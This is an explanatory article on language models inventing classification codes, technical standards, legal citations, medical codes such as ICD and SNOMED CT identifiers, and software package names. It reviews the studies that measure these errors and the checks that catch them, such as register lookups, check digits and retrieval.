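# Invented classifications and fabricated technical standards in language-model agents

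## What counts as an invented classification or a fabricated standard

Language models sometimes produce a code, category or numbered standard that looks right but that no responsible body ever issued. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a historical archive, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may give researchers "invented catalogue numbers", descriptions of documents that nobody wrote, and references to platforms that have never existed. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two such inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The ICRC sends people to its official online catalogue instead. Because the archive assigns the numbers and keeps the list of them, anyone can check a doubtful one.

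### Schemes, standards and the bodies behind them

A classification scheme is a published set of categories, with definitions, that some body maintains. Hospitals use such schemes for diagnoses, and carriers use one for dangerous goods. Each category has an identifier, which is the code, number or name that stands for it. The issuing body decides which identifiers exist and what they mean, and its current list of valid entries is the register. Registers are also common outside classification schemes. The ICRC's catalogue is a register of archive files, and SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, has a register of clinical codes. The public indexes where programmers look up software packages by name are also registers.

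The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a series of standards for registers. ISO/IEC (2019) list uniqueness, consistency and continuity among the qualities of a good classification scheme. A code is hardly worth looking up unless it refers to one thing and keeps that meaning. In a companion document, ISO/IEC (2023) say the purposes of registration are to identify an entry, record where it came from and monitor its quality.

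A technical standard is a numbered document of requirements that a standards body issues in dated editions. Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it more fully as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A language model cannot supply that approval, so even if it writes sensible requirements for pipe insulation and gives the document a number, the document is not a standard.

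Electropedia took its definition from ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), whose catalogue entry is typical of what a register contains. The Standards Council of Canada lists ISO/IEC Guide 2:2004 with its issuing body, number, year, publication date, the status "Published" and two codes, 01.040.01 and 01.120. The codes come from the International Classification for Standards (ICS), which sorts standards by subject, and 01.120 covers the general rules of standardization. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue, gives the same number and codes but a publication date one day later. Neither catalogue belongs to the issuing body. The one-day difference is harmless, but a similar error in the status or number would do harm.

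### How a model writes a code

A database looks up a code and returns either a stored row or nothing. A language model working alone generates the code by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the pieces before it, as it learned to do in training, and produces a long code in several fragments. Shao (2025) explains in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that these predictions rest on statistical patterns in the training data. A code that occurs often in those data will usually come out right, but a rare one may have the correct prefix and length with the wrong digits, because the form of a code is much more regular than its content. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who tracks invented court citations, makes the same point in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), saying that legal citations all share a format, "so it's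 easy for an AI to follow a template".

A model can reply that it does not know or that no entry fits, which is called abstention. The ICRC's further claim in its notice, that such tools cannot indicate that no information exists, is therefore too strong. But the model has to write the abstention, whereas a database returns an empty result automatically when nothing matches.

Developers can supply some of the missing information. In retrieval, software looks up passages or candidate entries and gives them to the model before it answers. In constrained output, the model can produce only values from a given list. Users can unintentionally mislead the model by naming a nonexistent code or disease in the request. This is called a planted premise, and the model may accept it or question it.

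An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as commands, database queries or forms. When asked for a customs code, a chatbot only displays one, whereas an agent may also enter it in the declaration and submit it.

### Five kinds of failure

A label can go wrong in five ways that concern the scheme or the standard itself.

- A nonexistent identifier appears in no edition of the register. In a Russian court case, a model cited point 15 of a high-court resolution that has only 14 points, according to CNews' *В Великобритании идут десятки судов с выдуманными нейросетями законами и показаниями свидетелей* (2026).
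- A withdrawn or superseded identifier was valid once. A model that recommends the 2004 edition of ISO/IEC 11179-1, on registers of data definitions, as current has missed the 2015 edition, which "cancels and replaces" it in the wording of ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, and the 2023 edition after that.
- A real identifier can come from the wrong scheme, edition or country. Suppose a form asks which industry a company works in, and the model enters 01.120, the ICS code for general rules of standardization.
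- A real identifier or standard can get credit for content it lacks. A model wrote a specification for chilled-water pipes with a vapour retarder "per ASTM C921", a standard that covers the properties of jacketing materials and sets no vapour-retarder criteria for the foam in question, as reviewers point out in NIA's *Bad Specs*. (The NIA is the National Insulation Association, an American trade body; ASTM International issues the standard.)
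- An invented category is a class or concept that no scheme or literature contains, whether or not it carries a code. Suppose an agent sorts parcels for a carrier and marks one "semi-hazardous", a class that the dangerous-goods rules do not have.

Lawyers have arrived at much the same divisions from their own cases. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, summarizes Charlotin's types: fabricated cases, false quotations from real cases or misrepresentations of them, and outdated authority. Charlotin has a separate tag for case law that a later court overturned, the legal counterpart of a superseded standard. He also tags fabricated "legal norms", meaning invented rules rather than invented judgments.

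### What an existence check catches

An existence check tests whether an identifier is in the register. It requires no knowledge of the subject, and software can run it in bulk. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers this way and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 nonexistent references for 2025 alone. A meaning check tests whether the entry's definition and scope fit the case, so someone who knows the case has to read the entry.

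An existence check against a complete register catches every nonexistent identifier. If the register lists only current entries, the check also catches withdrawn identifiers, but it cannot distinguish them from nonexistent ones without the older editions. Many catalogues keep old entries and mark their status. Searching these catalogues by number alone returns a match for a withdrawn standard, so the check has to read the status field too.

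When an agent gives a real code from the wrong scheme, the result of a check depends on which list the code is checked against. The code 01.120 passes against the ICS but fails against the list of industries that the form called for, unless the same string also stands for an industry. In that case, only a reader who knows the company will notice the error. Two national editions of one scheme may share most of their codes, and a match then proves even less.

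Looking up the code of an invented category immediately shows that it doesn't exist. When a category has only a name, a search may miss a real category listed under a synonym, so a failed search is weaker evidence of invention than it seems. The ICRC says a reference may be missing from its catalogue because the citation is incomplete or another institution holds the document.

A citation to a real standard passes every existence check, even if the writer misstates what the standard says or applies it too loosely. In the same pipe specification, the model called for insulation "per ASTM C534-19". That standard covers both sheets and tubes, and the specification should have asked for the tubular type because the job was pipes. NIA advises readers to confirm that the edition is current and then that the standard applies to what they are specifying. Checking whether it applies requires reading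 the text, but ASTM International's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* prohibits anyone from entering its standards into AI tools, under penalty of losing access. An agent could find C921 in a public catalogue and have no permitted way to read what it covers.

The vendor LawDistrict reviewed 3,609 documented errors in court filings. According to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were cases that do not exist, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were false quotations. On these figures, checking only whether a case exists would miss nearly half of the errors. The true share could well be higher, because LawDistrict could count only errors that somebody had caught, and Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that wholly fabricated cases are the easiest kind to catch with verification tools.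 Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) also includes arguments that quietly hurt the client, which no register will expose.

Scientific citations have the same problem. PsyPost's *ChatGPT hallucinates fake but plausible scientific citations at a staggering rate* reports that a researcher named MacDonald examined 300 citations from ChatGPT and found that 32.3% were fabricated. Some of the citations had a valid DOI, the permanent identifier of a scientific article, but it led to an article with a different title or different authors, so checking only that the DOI existed would not have revealed the error.

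Newer models seem much less likely to cite sources that don't exist, at least academic ones. Researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 with old trick prompts and found that the new ones almost never cite nonexistent papers, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher, cautioned that fabricated references in published papers have still increased since 2023, probably because more people use models, including older ones. Academic papers are also among the best-documented things on the internet, so the same progress can't be assumed for the codes of a national customs tariff.

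### Mistakes, lies and court citations

Fabrication differs from an ordinary mistake, which is the choice of a wrong but real entry. A clerk who files a fracture of the left wrist under the code for the right wrist has described the patient wrongly, but the code exists in the right scheme and keeps its published meaning. Somebody can find that error by comparing the record with the wrist. A fabricated code implies that the issuing body has an entry it does not have, or that an entry covers something it does not cover, so somebody has to check the register to find it. A real code from the wrong scheme is a borderline case, but it counts as a fabrication because the form presents it as part of a scheme that never defined it that way.

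Fabrication also differs from lying, which means saying something other than what one believes in order to deceive. Shao argues that AI hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) arise without beliefs or an intention to deceive. People who pass the output on, however, can act in bad faith. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers submitted at least six nonexistent decisions that ChatGPT had written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when the court challenged the decisions, the lawyers at first stood by them and even produced purported copies, which had also come from ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 sanction. The copies also show that asking the same model again does not verify that a source exists.

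Fabricated court citations of this sort are the best-known problem related to invented codes. Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases with hallucinated material by 23 November 2026, though *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the quarterly number fell from 462 at the start of the year to 376 in the third quarter. A citation points to one document that is supposed to support an argument, whereas a classification code puts a thing into a class and so determines which rules apply to it. Courts also have an opposing party with every reason to look the citation up, which most offices lack.

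### Why an agent raises the stakes

Fabricated text can acquire legal force even when people are involved. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts how a federal court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order containing a nonexistent appellate decision and fabricated excerpts of legislation. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the court later acknowledged that the draft should never have reached the docket. In October 2026 an appeals court vacated the resulting injunction and moved the case to another judge. The tool was not an agent, and a clerk and a judge both had the chance to read the text before it took effect. Lawyers could also contest it afterwards.

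An agent's label often goes straight into an action without a person reading it first. For example, an agent that fills in a shipping declaration writes a dangerous-goods class, and the carrier's software may choose the packing and storage place from that class alone. Each later program treats the entry as an established fact. If the form checks only that the code has the right length and characters, it will accept a fabricated one, because a model reproduces those features best.

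## Medical codes that do not exist

Medical coding turns a patient's record into standard codes, which hospitals use for billing, statistics and research. The work is difficult and slow, so many people would like to hand it to a language model. Each coding scheme has a register of valid codes, so researchers can count how many of a model's codes do not exist.

### Early tests on billing codes

American hospitals code diagnoses on their bills using a national edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). ICD-10-CM replaced the ninth revision, ICD-9-CM, in 2015. Bills list procedures under a separate scheme, Current Procedural Terminology (CPT).

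*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 7,697 ICD-9-CM codes, 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes and 3,673 CPT codes from the records of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. The researchers gave each model the standard description of each code and asked for the code. GPT-4, the best of the four, returned the exact code for 45.9% of the ICD-9-CM descriptions, 33.9% of the ICD-10-CM descriptions and 49.8% of the CPT descriptions. Llama 2, the weakest, scored below 3% in every scheme.

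Most of GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes for something else. Nonexistent codes made up 2.9% of its wrong answers in ICD-9-CM, 18.5% in ICD-10-CM and 6.1% in CPT, which works out to roughly 1.6%, 12% and 3% of all its answers. In a typical example from Mount Sinai's press release *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), GPT-4 was asked for the code for "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction" and gave the code for "nodular prostate". That answer would pass an existence check, and only someone who compares the two descriptions would notice the missing detail.

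Each further character in an ICD code narrows the category, and GPT-4's errors tended to begin after the first three. The model often identified the right family of conditions but gave a wrong or invented ending. It was much more accurate on codes that hospitals use often. The full list weights a rarely used code the same as one that Mount Sinai recorded 140,560 times in a year. When Soroush and colleagues instead drew 200 ICD-10-CM codes in proportion to their use, GPT-4 got 75.5% exactly right.

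The worst result was for ICD-10-PCS, a coding scheme for hospital procedures. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2023) asked for 100 of these codes in an earlier, separate test, reported in *Assessing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Generating International Classification of Diseases Billing Codes*. GPT-4 got none right, and 61 of its answers were codes that do not exist. All of these models are now old, and none had search results or tools during testing.

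Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, tested whether models can identify fake medical codes. They made fakes that closely resembled real ICD codes, for instance by altering the last character, and mixed them into lists of real ones. They then told eight models to name the conditions for the real codes only. GPT-4 skipped 36% of the fakes, and the other seven models skipped none. When Lee and Lindsey asked the models to pick out the fakes directly, no model found more than 45%.

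Most of the scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the test probably used about eleven fakes, too few to rank the models. One of the seven zeros also belongs to Meditron, a model with extra medical training that often failed to follow the prompts. Still, six other models scored zero on the same task, which is hard to attribute to chance. Gemini and Claude consistently warned that their answers might be wrong, which a person can act on, but a billing form has no field for such a warning.

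Extra medical training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*, Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues gave a later Meditron model 200 fictitious emergency cases and asked it for ICD-10 and SNOMED CT codes. Doctors and nurses rated only 2% of the answers acceptable for relevance and completeness, although they thought the model understood the question in 76% of cases. The raters did not count nonexistent codes separately.

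### How a SNOMED CT identifier is built

SNOMED CT is much larger and more detailed than the billing schemes. A billing code describes a condition or procedure for the whole document, whereas a SNOMED CT identifier attaches to a single phrase in a doctor's note. SNOMED International issues and maintains the core vocabulary, and authorised organisations such as national health services publish extensions to it.

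SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* explains that the digits of a SNOMED CT identifier do not indicate its meaning. They do show what type of entry the identifier stands for, where it came from and whether it is well formed. Unlike ICD codes that begin alike, which usually name related conditions, SNOMED CT identifiers that begin alike may have nothing in common, so a model that gets the first half of an identifier right is no closer to the correct meaning.

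SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* gives 100005 as the lowest identifier that a concept can have. It has three parts:

- The last digit, 5, is the check digit, which software can calculate from the other digits.
- The two digits before it, 00, are the partition identifier. They mark the entry as a concept from the core vocabulary.
- The remaining digits, 100, are the item identifier. According to SNOMED International's *Item-Identifier Digits*, these numbers usually follow the order in which entries joined the vocabulary.

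An identifier from an extension also contains a namespace, a seven-digit number identifying the organisation that created the entry. For example, 11000001102 consists of item 1, namespace 1000001, partition 10 and check digit 2.

The check digit uses Verhoeff's method, which SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* explains with sample code. Software reads the identifier from right to left and keeps a running value that starts at 0. It replaces each digit with another according to its position, then looks up the new digit and the running value in a fixed ten-by-ten table to get the next running value. The identifier passes if the final value is 0. For 100005, the running value goes from 0 to 5, 9, 4, 7, 3 and back to 0. For 100006, it ends at 1, so that identifier cannot exist.

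The order of the two numbers matters in the table, so 5 combined with 1 gives 9, but 1 combined with 5 gives 6. The method can therefore detect when somebody has swapped two digits. It catches every error in a single digit and every swap of neighbouring digits, and it misses only 2% to 3% of the errors that people typically make.

SNOMED International's *Check-digit* says that the final digit of a SNOMED identifier is there to catch typing and copying errors. It can also expose fabricated identifiers. Only one of the ten possible final digits is valid for any given sequence of preceding digits, so a model that guesses the final digit will be wrong about nine times in ten. To do better, the model would have to remember the whole identifier or calculate the check digit.

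### Three models and four ways of asking

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested three much newer models on this vocabulary, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They used 272 discharge summaries, the reports hospitals write when a patient leaves, and kept 68 of them, with 24,087 labelled phrases, for testing. The scores appear to come from those 68. They counted a code as nonexistent if it was missing from the 1 March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT, which was current at the time.

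Each model did the task in four settings.

- With the phrases given, the model received the summary and the exact phrases to code, fifty at a time. It had to supply one identifier for each.
- End to end, the model received only the summary. It had to find the phrases, state the character positions at which each one began and ended, and supply the identifiers.
- In the mention setting, the model also found the phrases itself, but it only had to copy each phrase and say which occurrence it meant. Software then located the phrase, so the model had no characters to count.
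- With retrieval, the model listed the phrases without any codes. Software compared each phrase with the official names in SNOMED CT and returned the five closest, and the model chose from those five.

The comparison in the retrieval setting uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Born and colleagues report the share of nonexistent codes in two ways, and the results are far apart. One rate counts every code a model wrote, including repeats, and the other counts each distinct code once. Suppose a model writes the correct code for high blood pressure eight times and two different nonexistent codes once each. The first rate is then 20% (2 of 10) and the second is 67% (2 of 3).

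| Setting | Model | Nonexistent, of all codes written | Nonexistent, of distinct codes | Malformed, of distinct codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases given | GPT-5.2 | 14.28% | 38.19% | 36.88% |
| Phrases given | Opus 4.6 | 13.57% | 34.47% | 34.07% |
| Phrases given | Sonnet 4.5 | 19.34% | 52.50% | 51.49% |
| End to end | GPT-5.2 | 12.21% | 19.47% | 18.72% |
| End to end | Opus 4.6 | 13.61% | 42.21% | 41.60% |
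| End to end | Sonnet 4.5 | 18.84% | 55.04% | 54.46% |
| Mention | GPT-5.2 | 13.61% | 28.31% | 27.71% |
| Mention | Opus 4.6 | 10.89% | 24.94% | 24.80% |
| Mention | Sonnet 4.5 | 17.79% | 34.53% | 34.07% |
| Retrieval | GPT-5.2 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Retrieval | Opus 4.6 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Retrieval | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without retrieval, about 11% to 19% of the codes that the models wrote did not exist. A hospital could use this rate to estimate how many entries in its records would be bad. The rate for distinct codes, about 19% to 55%, says more about what the models know, because it counts each common code only once. The two rates differ because a few nonexistent codes recur often while many appear only once or a few times. A list of known bad codes would therefore be a poor filter, since most of the nonexistent codes in the next batch would be new.

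Every model wrote a larger share of nonexistent codes when it was given the right phrases than when it picked its own in the mention setting. Born and colleagues call this paradoxical, but a fairly simple explanation is that a model picking its own phrases can skip the ones it cannot code. The prompt that supplied the phrases required exactly one code for each and gave no way to abstain. Allowing models to abstain was not enough by itself, though, since 12% to 19% of their codes still did not exist under the end-to-end prompt, which told them to write a row of zeros when they were uncertain.

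Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these percentages may not hold for current systems. The newer models' progress on academic references might not extend to numeric codes.

### What the wrong codes looked like

Nearly all the nonexistent codes were malformed, meaning that they broke SNOMED CT's own rules for building an identifier. For Opus end to end, 42.21% of distinct codes did not exist and 41.60% were malformed. A program that knew only the format rules, and had no copy of the register, would have caught 41.60 of those 42.21 percentage points. Across the nine combinations without retrieval, it would have caught between 96% and 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes. (The paper's conclusion puts the malformed share at about a third of the erroneous codes, but its tables do not support that.)

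Almost all of these detections come from the check digit, which was wrong in more than 99% of the nonexistent codes in most settings. GPT-5.2 was the exception in the mention setting, where 27% of its nonexistent codes also had an invalid partition identifier. A checksum takes a few lines of code and needs no licence or internet connection, so there is little excuse for letting an agent file SNOMED CT codes without one.

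Only 1% to 4% of the nonexistent codes are well formed, although about one invented code in ten would pass the checksum if a model guessed the last digit at random. Part of the explanation may be that SNOMED International assigns item numbers more or less in sequence, which leaves few gaps among the lower ones. An invented code that happens to pass the checksum may then match a real entry for some unrelated condition, and the study would count it as real. If so, the models invented somewhat more codes than the table shows, and an existence check cannot detect the rest.

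Without retrieval, between 3.6% and 4.7% of distinct codes were inactive, meaning that the register still lists them but marks them as withdrawn. The study must have counted inactive codes as existing, because for Opus end to end, the malformed and inactive codes together exceed the nonexistent total. Inactive codes have correct check digits, and only a check of the status field will catch them. Old text on the internet rarely includes the edition a code belongs to, so a model has little chance of learning which codes have lapsed.

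The models also mixed codes from several extensions. With the phrases given, Opus used codes from two, those of the United Kingdom's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. Sonnet used codes from ten extensions end to end. Born and colleagues regard this as a subtle inconsistency, because each organisation chose its concepts for its own purposes. But a code with a foreign namespace is not necessarily wrong. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial coding service that they tested for comparison, gave codes from 14 extensions but no nonexistent codes, so by the study's definition all of its codes must be in the US edition. The namespace records who created an entry, and another publisher can evidently include it later.

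The model invented about a dozen of the namespaces, making up an organisation's number as well as a code. One of them, 3000119, does not appear in the registry of namespaces.

GPT-5.2 in particular often gave codes from other schemes despite the instruction to use SNOMED CT. One such scheme was LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests and other observations. For "MCV", a measure of the size of red blood cells, it sometimes gave LOINC 787-2, which is the correct LOINC code for that test. At other times it gave 33728-7, the code for the largest dimension of a tumour. Both codes fail a check against SNOMED CT. Software that also looked them up in LOINC could find that 787-2 matches the right test and then search for the SNOMED CT equivalent.

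The phrases that drew the most nonexistent codes were much the same for all three models. Most were short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV, MCH, RDW and WBC. Many of the phrases had a valid SNOMED CT code, so the inventions were not mainly due to missing entries. Born and colleagues examined the top 100 phrases for each model and found that, even where the models chose the phrases themselves, 50% to 81% had a valid code in the labelled data. Rare or highly specific concepts drew only slightly more invented codes.

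### Real codes with the wrong meaning

A checksum cannot detect a real code assigned to the wrong phrase, and the models made this error much more often than they gave nonexistent codes. When the models were given the phrases, Opus returned the expected code for 45% of them, a nonexistent code for 14% and a real but different code for 41%. The shares were 39%, 19% and 42% for Sonnet, and 30%, 14% and 56% for GPT-5.2. A perfect existence check would therefore have caught only between a fifth and a third of the codes that differed from the expected ones.

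Those accuracy figures need more caution than the counts of nonexistent codes. The study comes from Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing system for medical coding. The original labels on the discharge summaries were inconsistent, so the researchers relabelled them with the company's software. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then removed 13% of the new labels as wrong or irrelevant, some of them by mistake. For example, it rejected "VII" as a label for the facial nerve because VII is a cranial nerve, although the facial nerve is cranial nerve VII. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the relabelling favours their product and present the product's score only as an upper bound.

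A model can also lose points for a defensible answer. If it labels "left" and "right" separately where the reference has a single label for both, standard scoring counts that as an error. Some of the 41% to 56% are probably near misses like GPT-4's prostate code, so the share of harmful errors is lower by an unknown amount.

Whether a code exists depends on the US edition of SNOMED CT, which Emtelligent does not control, and not on anybody's labels. But the company wrote the prompts, and it would gain if the general models looked bad. The researchers say they tried several versions of the prompts and used the best. They also say extended reasoning lowered accuracy, so they had the models answer more or less directly. A working agent would be more likely to reason at length and look codes up, which the settings without retrieval do not measure.

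### What retrieval changed

Retrieval almost completely stopped the fabrication. GPT-5.2 wrote no nonexistent codes, and the two Claude models wrote one each, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and "foot drop". The models chose from a list of five candidates but still had to type out the code, and nothing forced them to copy it correctly. Constraining the output to valid ICD-10 codes would have prevented both errors. The share of inactive codes also fell below 1%.

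Accuracy appears to have fallen sharply with retrieval. F1, the usual measure, combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the expected labels it found) and is high only if both are. The best F1 was 61% without retrieval, for Opus in the mention setting, and 23% with retrieval, again for Opus.

The search step is the most likely source of the errors. If the right code is not among the five candidates, the model can only choose a wrong one or abstain. Hospital shorthand makes the search hard. For example, one summary contains "AnGap", for which the expected entry is "Serum anion gap measurement (procedure)", and this is close to the more general "Anion gap measurement (procedure)". Born and colleagues fixed the number of candidates at five and did not try to find the best setting, because they were mainly interested in whether retrieval prevents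 fabrication.

The size of the loss is in doubt, though, because another measure in the same study rose with retrieval. This measure compares the characters that the model labelled with each concept to the characters labelled with that concept in the reference. Opus rose from 9% in the mention setting to 15% with retrieval, or from 27% to 45% when related concepts received partial credit. The paper does not explain the conflict. The F1 figures are also odd, because Opus apparently found the right code for 55% of the phrases when it had to locate them itself, but for only 45% when it was given the phrases. Perhaps the scoring differs between the settings. Retrieval certainly removed the invented codes, but it would be rash to conclude that it reduced accuracy by two thirds.

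Retrieval gave much better results in a study of another scheme. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on ICPC-2, a classification for primary care. They gave each model a clinical expression in Brazilian Portuguese and results from a search engine, then asked for the best code. With the number of search results that worked best, 28 models reached an F1 above 0.8, and the best, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87. Most models returned valid codes in the right format, although the smallest struggled with it.

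These models scored higher than the ones in the SNOMED CT study despite being older, but their task was easier in almost every respect. ICPC-2 has about 1,300 categories, whereas the annotations that Emtelligent used to train its own software cover 380,588 SNOMED CT identifiers. The 437 expressions came from real queries to an ICPC-2 search engine, so someone had already extracted each phrase and put it in searchable form. In the SNOMED CT study, the models had to find thousands of phrases in long hospital documents, and every phrase they missed lowered their recall.

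De Almeida and colleagues also had far better material to search. Their 73,563 expressions included colloquial terms and acronyms and averaged more than fifty per category, whereas the SNOMED CT search compared phrases with one official name per concept. The ICPC-2 models then received between 10 and 200 search results, compared with five for the SNOMED CT models.

The scores are also not quite comparable. In the ICPC-2 study, leaving the answer blank lowered a model's F1 only if the search results included a relevant code. This is a reasonable way to test how well models choose from a list, but it leaves out cases where the search engine failed and the model abstained, which a hospital would notice.

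A much simpler program, which used no language model and always took the first search result, did nearly as well, with an F1 of 0.80. The best model improved on this by about seven points, and GPT-4o with ten search results did worse, at 0.77. Most of the success therefore comes from the search engine and the list of expressions people compiled for it. De Almeida and colleagues estimate that a better search engine could add up to four more points.

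## Software packages that were never published

Unlike SNOMED CT, the package registries where programmers get much of their code accept additions from almost anyone, so a name that a language model invents today may be a real entry next month.

### Packages and registries

Programmers reuse a lot of code written by others. This code comes in packages, which contain smaller units called modules. A command such as `pip install` followed by a package's name downloads and installs the package from a public registry, where the name identifies it. An import statement in the program then loads a module from the package. The main registries are the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python and npm for JavaScript.

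A module can have a different name from its package. For example, programmers install `opencv-python` but import `cv2`. An import statement is therefore poor evidence of which package the author meant, so invented package names are harder to count than invented medical codes.

If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the install command fails with an error and the programmer loses only a few minutes. But somebody may later register the name and publish malicious code under it, which the same command would then install. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, from "slop", a word for low-quality AI output, and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled versions of popular names. Andrew Nesbitt writes in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) that a fellow developer, Seth Larson, suggested the word to him in April 2025.

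### The first large count

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the task. They looked up every name in lists of PyPI and npm packages dated 10 January 2024.

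The models gave 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) did not exist. Counting repeated names once, the models invented 205,474 names. On average, the commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the names they gave, while the open models, which anyone can download and run, invented 21.7%.

Models often repeated an invented package name when given the same prompt again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one model.

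Few of the invented Python names were outdated or misspelled. Only 0.17% belonged to packages that had been on PyPI but no longer were. About 13% were within two characters of a real name, while nearly half differed from every real name by six characters or more. Real npm packages accounted for 8.7% of the invented names, so in those cases the model had given a real name from the wrong registry.

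Some models were fairly good at recognising invented package names afterwards. When the researchers asked four models whether a given name was a valid Python package, three answered correctly more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, classified most names as valid. The three did better than the models in Lee and Lindsey's test on fake ICD codes, which scored poorly. Package names are mostly made of ordinary words and appear widely online, which may make a false one easier to recognise than a false string of digits.

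### Five newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. He released the study in May 2026 and revised it heavily in November. These are the revised figures, from 199,840 answers:

| Model | Nonexistent, of Python names | Nonexistent, of JavaScript names | Nonexistent, of all names | Answers with a nonexistent name |
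|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of its package names but had the smallest share of answers with an invented name, mainly because it declined or gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it may do better in normal use.

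DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the group, is no worse than the commercial ones, which is a large change from 2024. The best models have barely improved. GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.76% of its package names in the earlier study, counting both languages together, and the best newer model invented 3.63%.

The two studies collected names slightly differently. Spracklen and colleagues asked the models for lists of packages and avoided import statements, because these name modules rather than packages. Churilov read the import statements and install commands and did not ask for lists. It is hard to say which method gives the higher rate. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look lower than they are.

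How often models invent package names depends heavily on the type of prompt. Across the five models, 2% to 3% of names were invented in response to the Stack Overflow questions, and about 5% in response to prompts that a model had written from package descriptions. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python exercises that use mainstream packages, and found almost no invented names. An agent doing routine work with popular packages will probably rarely invent names. The risk is greater with obscure packages, just as GPT-4 did worse on rarely used diagnosis codes.

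All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but 42% of all invented names when repeats are counted. A list of known invented names would therefore catch a good share of the errors, unlike a similar list of SNOMED CT codes. It would catch fewer on other prompts, because the 104 names come from a single set of prompts.

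About half of the shared names differ from a registered package's name by one character. Others extend a real naming pattern to packages that don't exist. For instance, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, which look like separate packages, but Ember supplies them only inside its main package. Only the Ember organisation can register names that begin with `@ember/`, because it owns that prefix, whereas PyPI has no such prefixes.

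Within about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, and he points out that researchers and defenders also reserve names.

He had also accidentally left the list of shared names public for most of that time. This made no visible difference, since people registered one of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. But the groups are small, so the comparison could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10%.

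### How the study corrected its own counts

The first three versions of Churilov's study reported invented-name rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names. In those versions, he counted a name as invented if it was missing from package lists from 2025, although the models wrote their answers in April 2026. For the fourth version, he checked the live registries. He looked up each name in two ways on each of two days and counted it as absent only if all four lookups agreed. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth, and the number of shared names fell to 104.

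Outdated lists caused only part of the error. Across the five models, the revision removed 1,592 mentions of supposedly invented names. About 57% were correct import statements in which the module and the package have different names, as with `cv2`. About 19% were packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists. Another 19% were strings that the registries would not accept as names.

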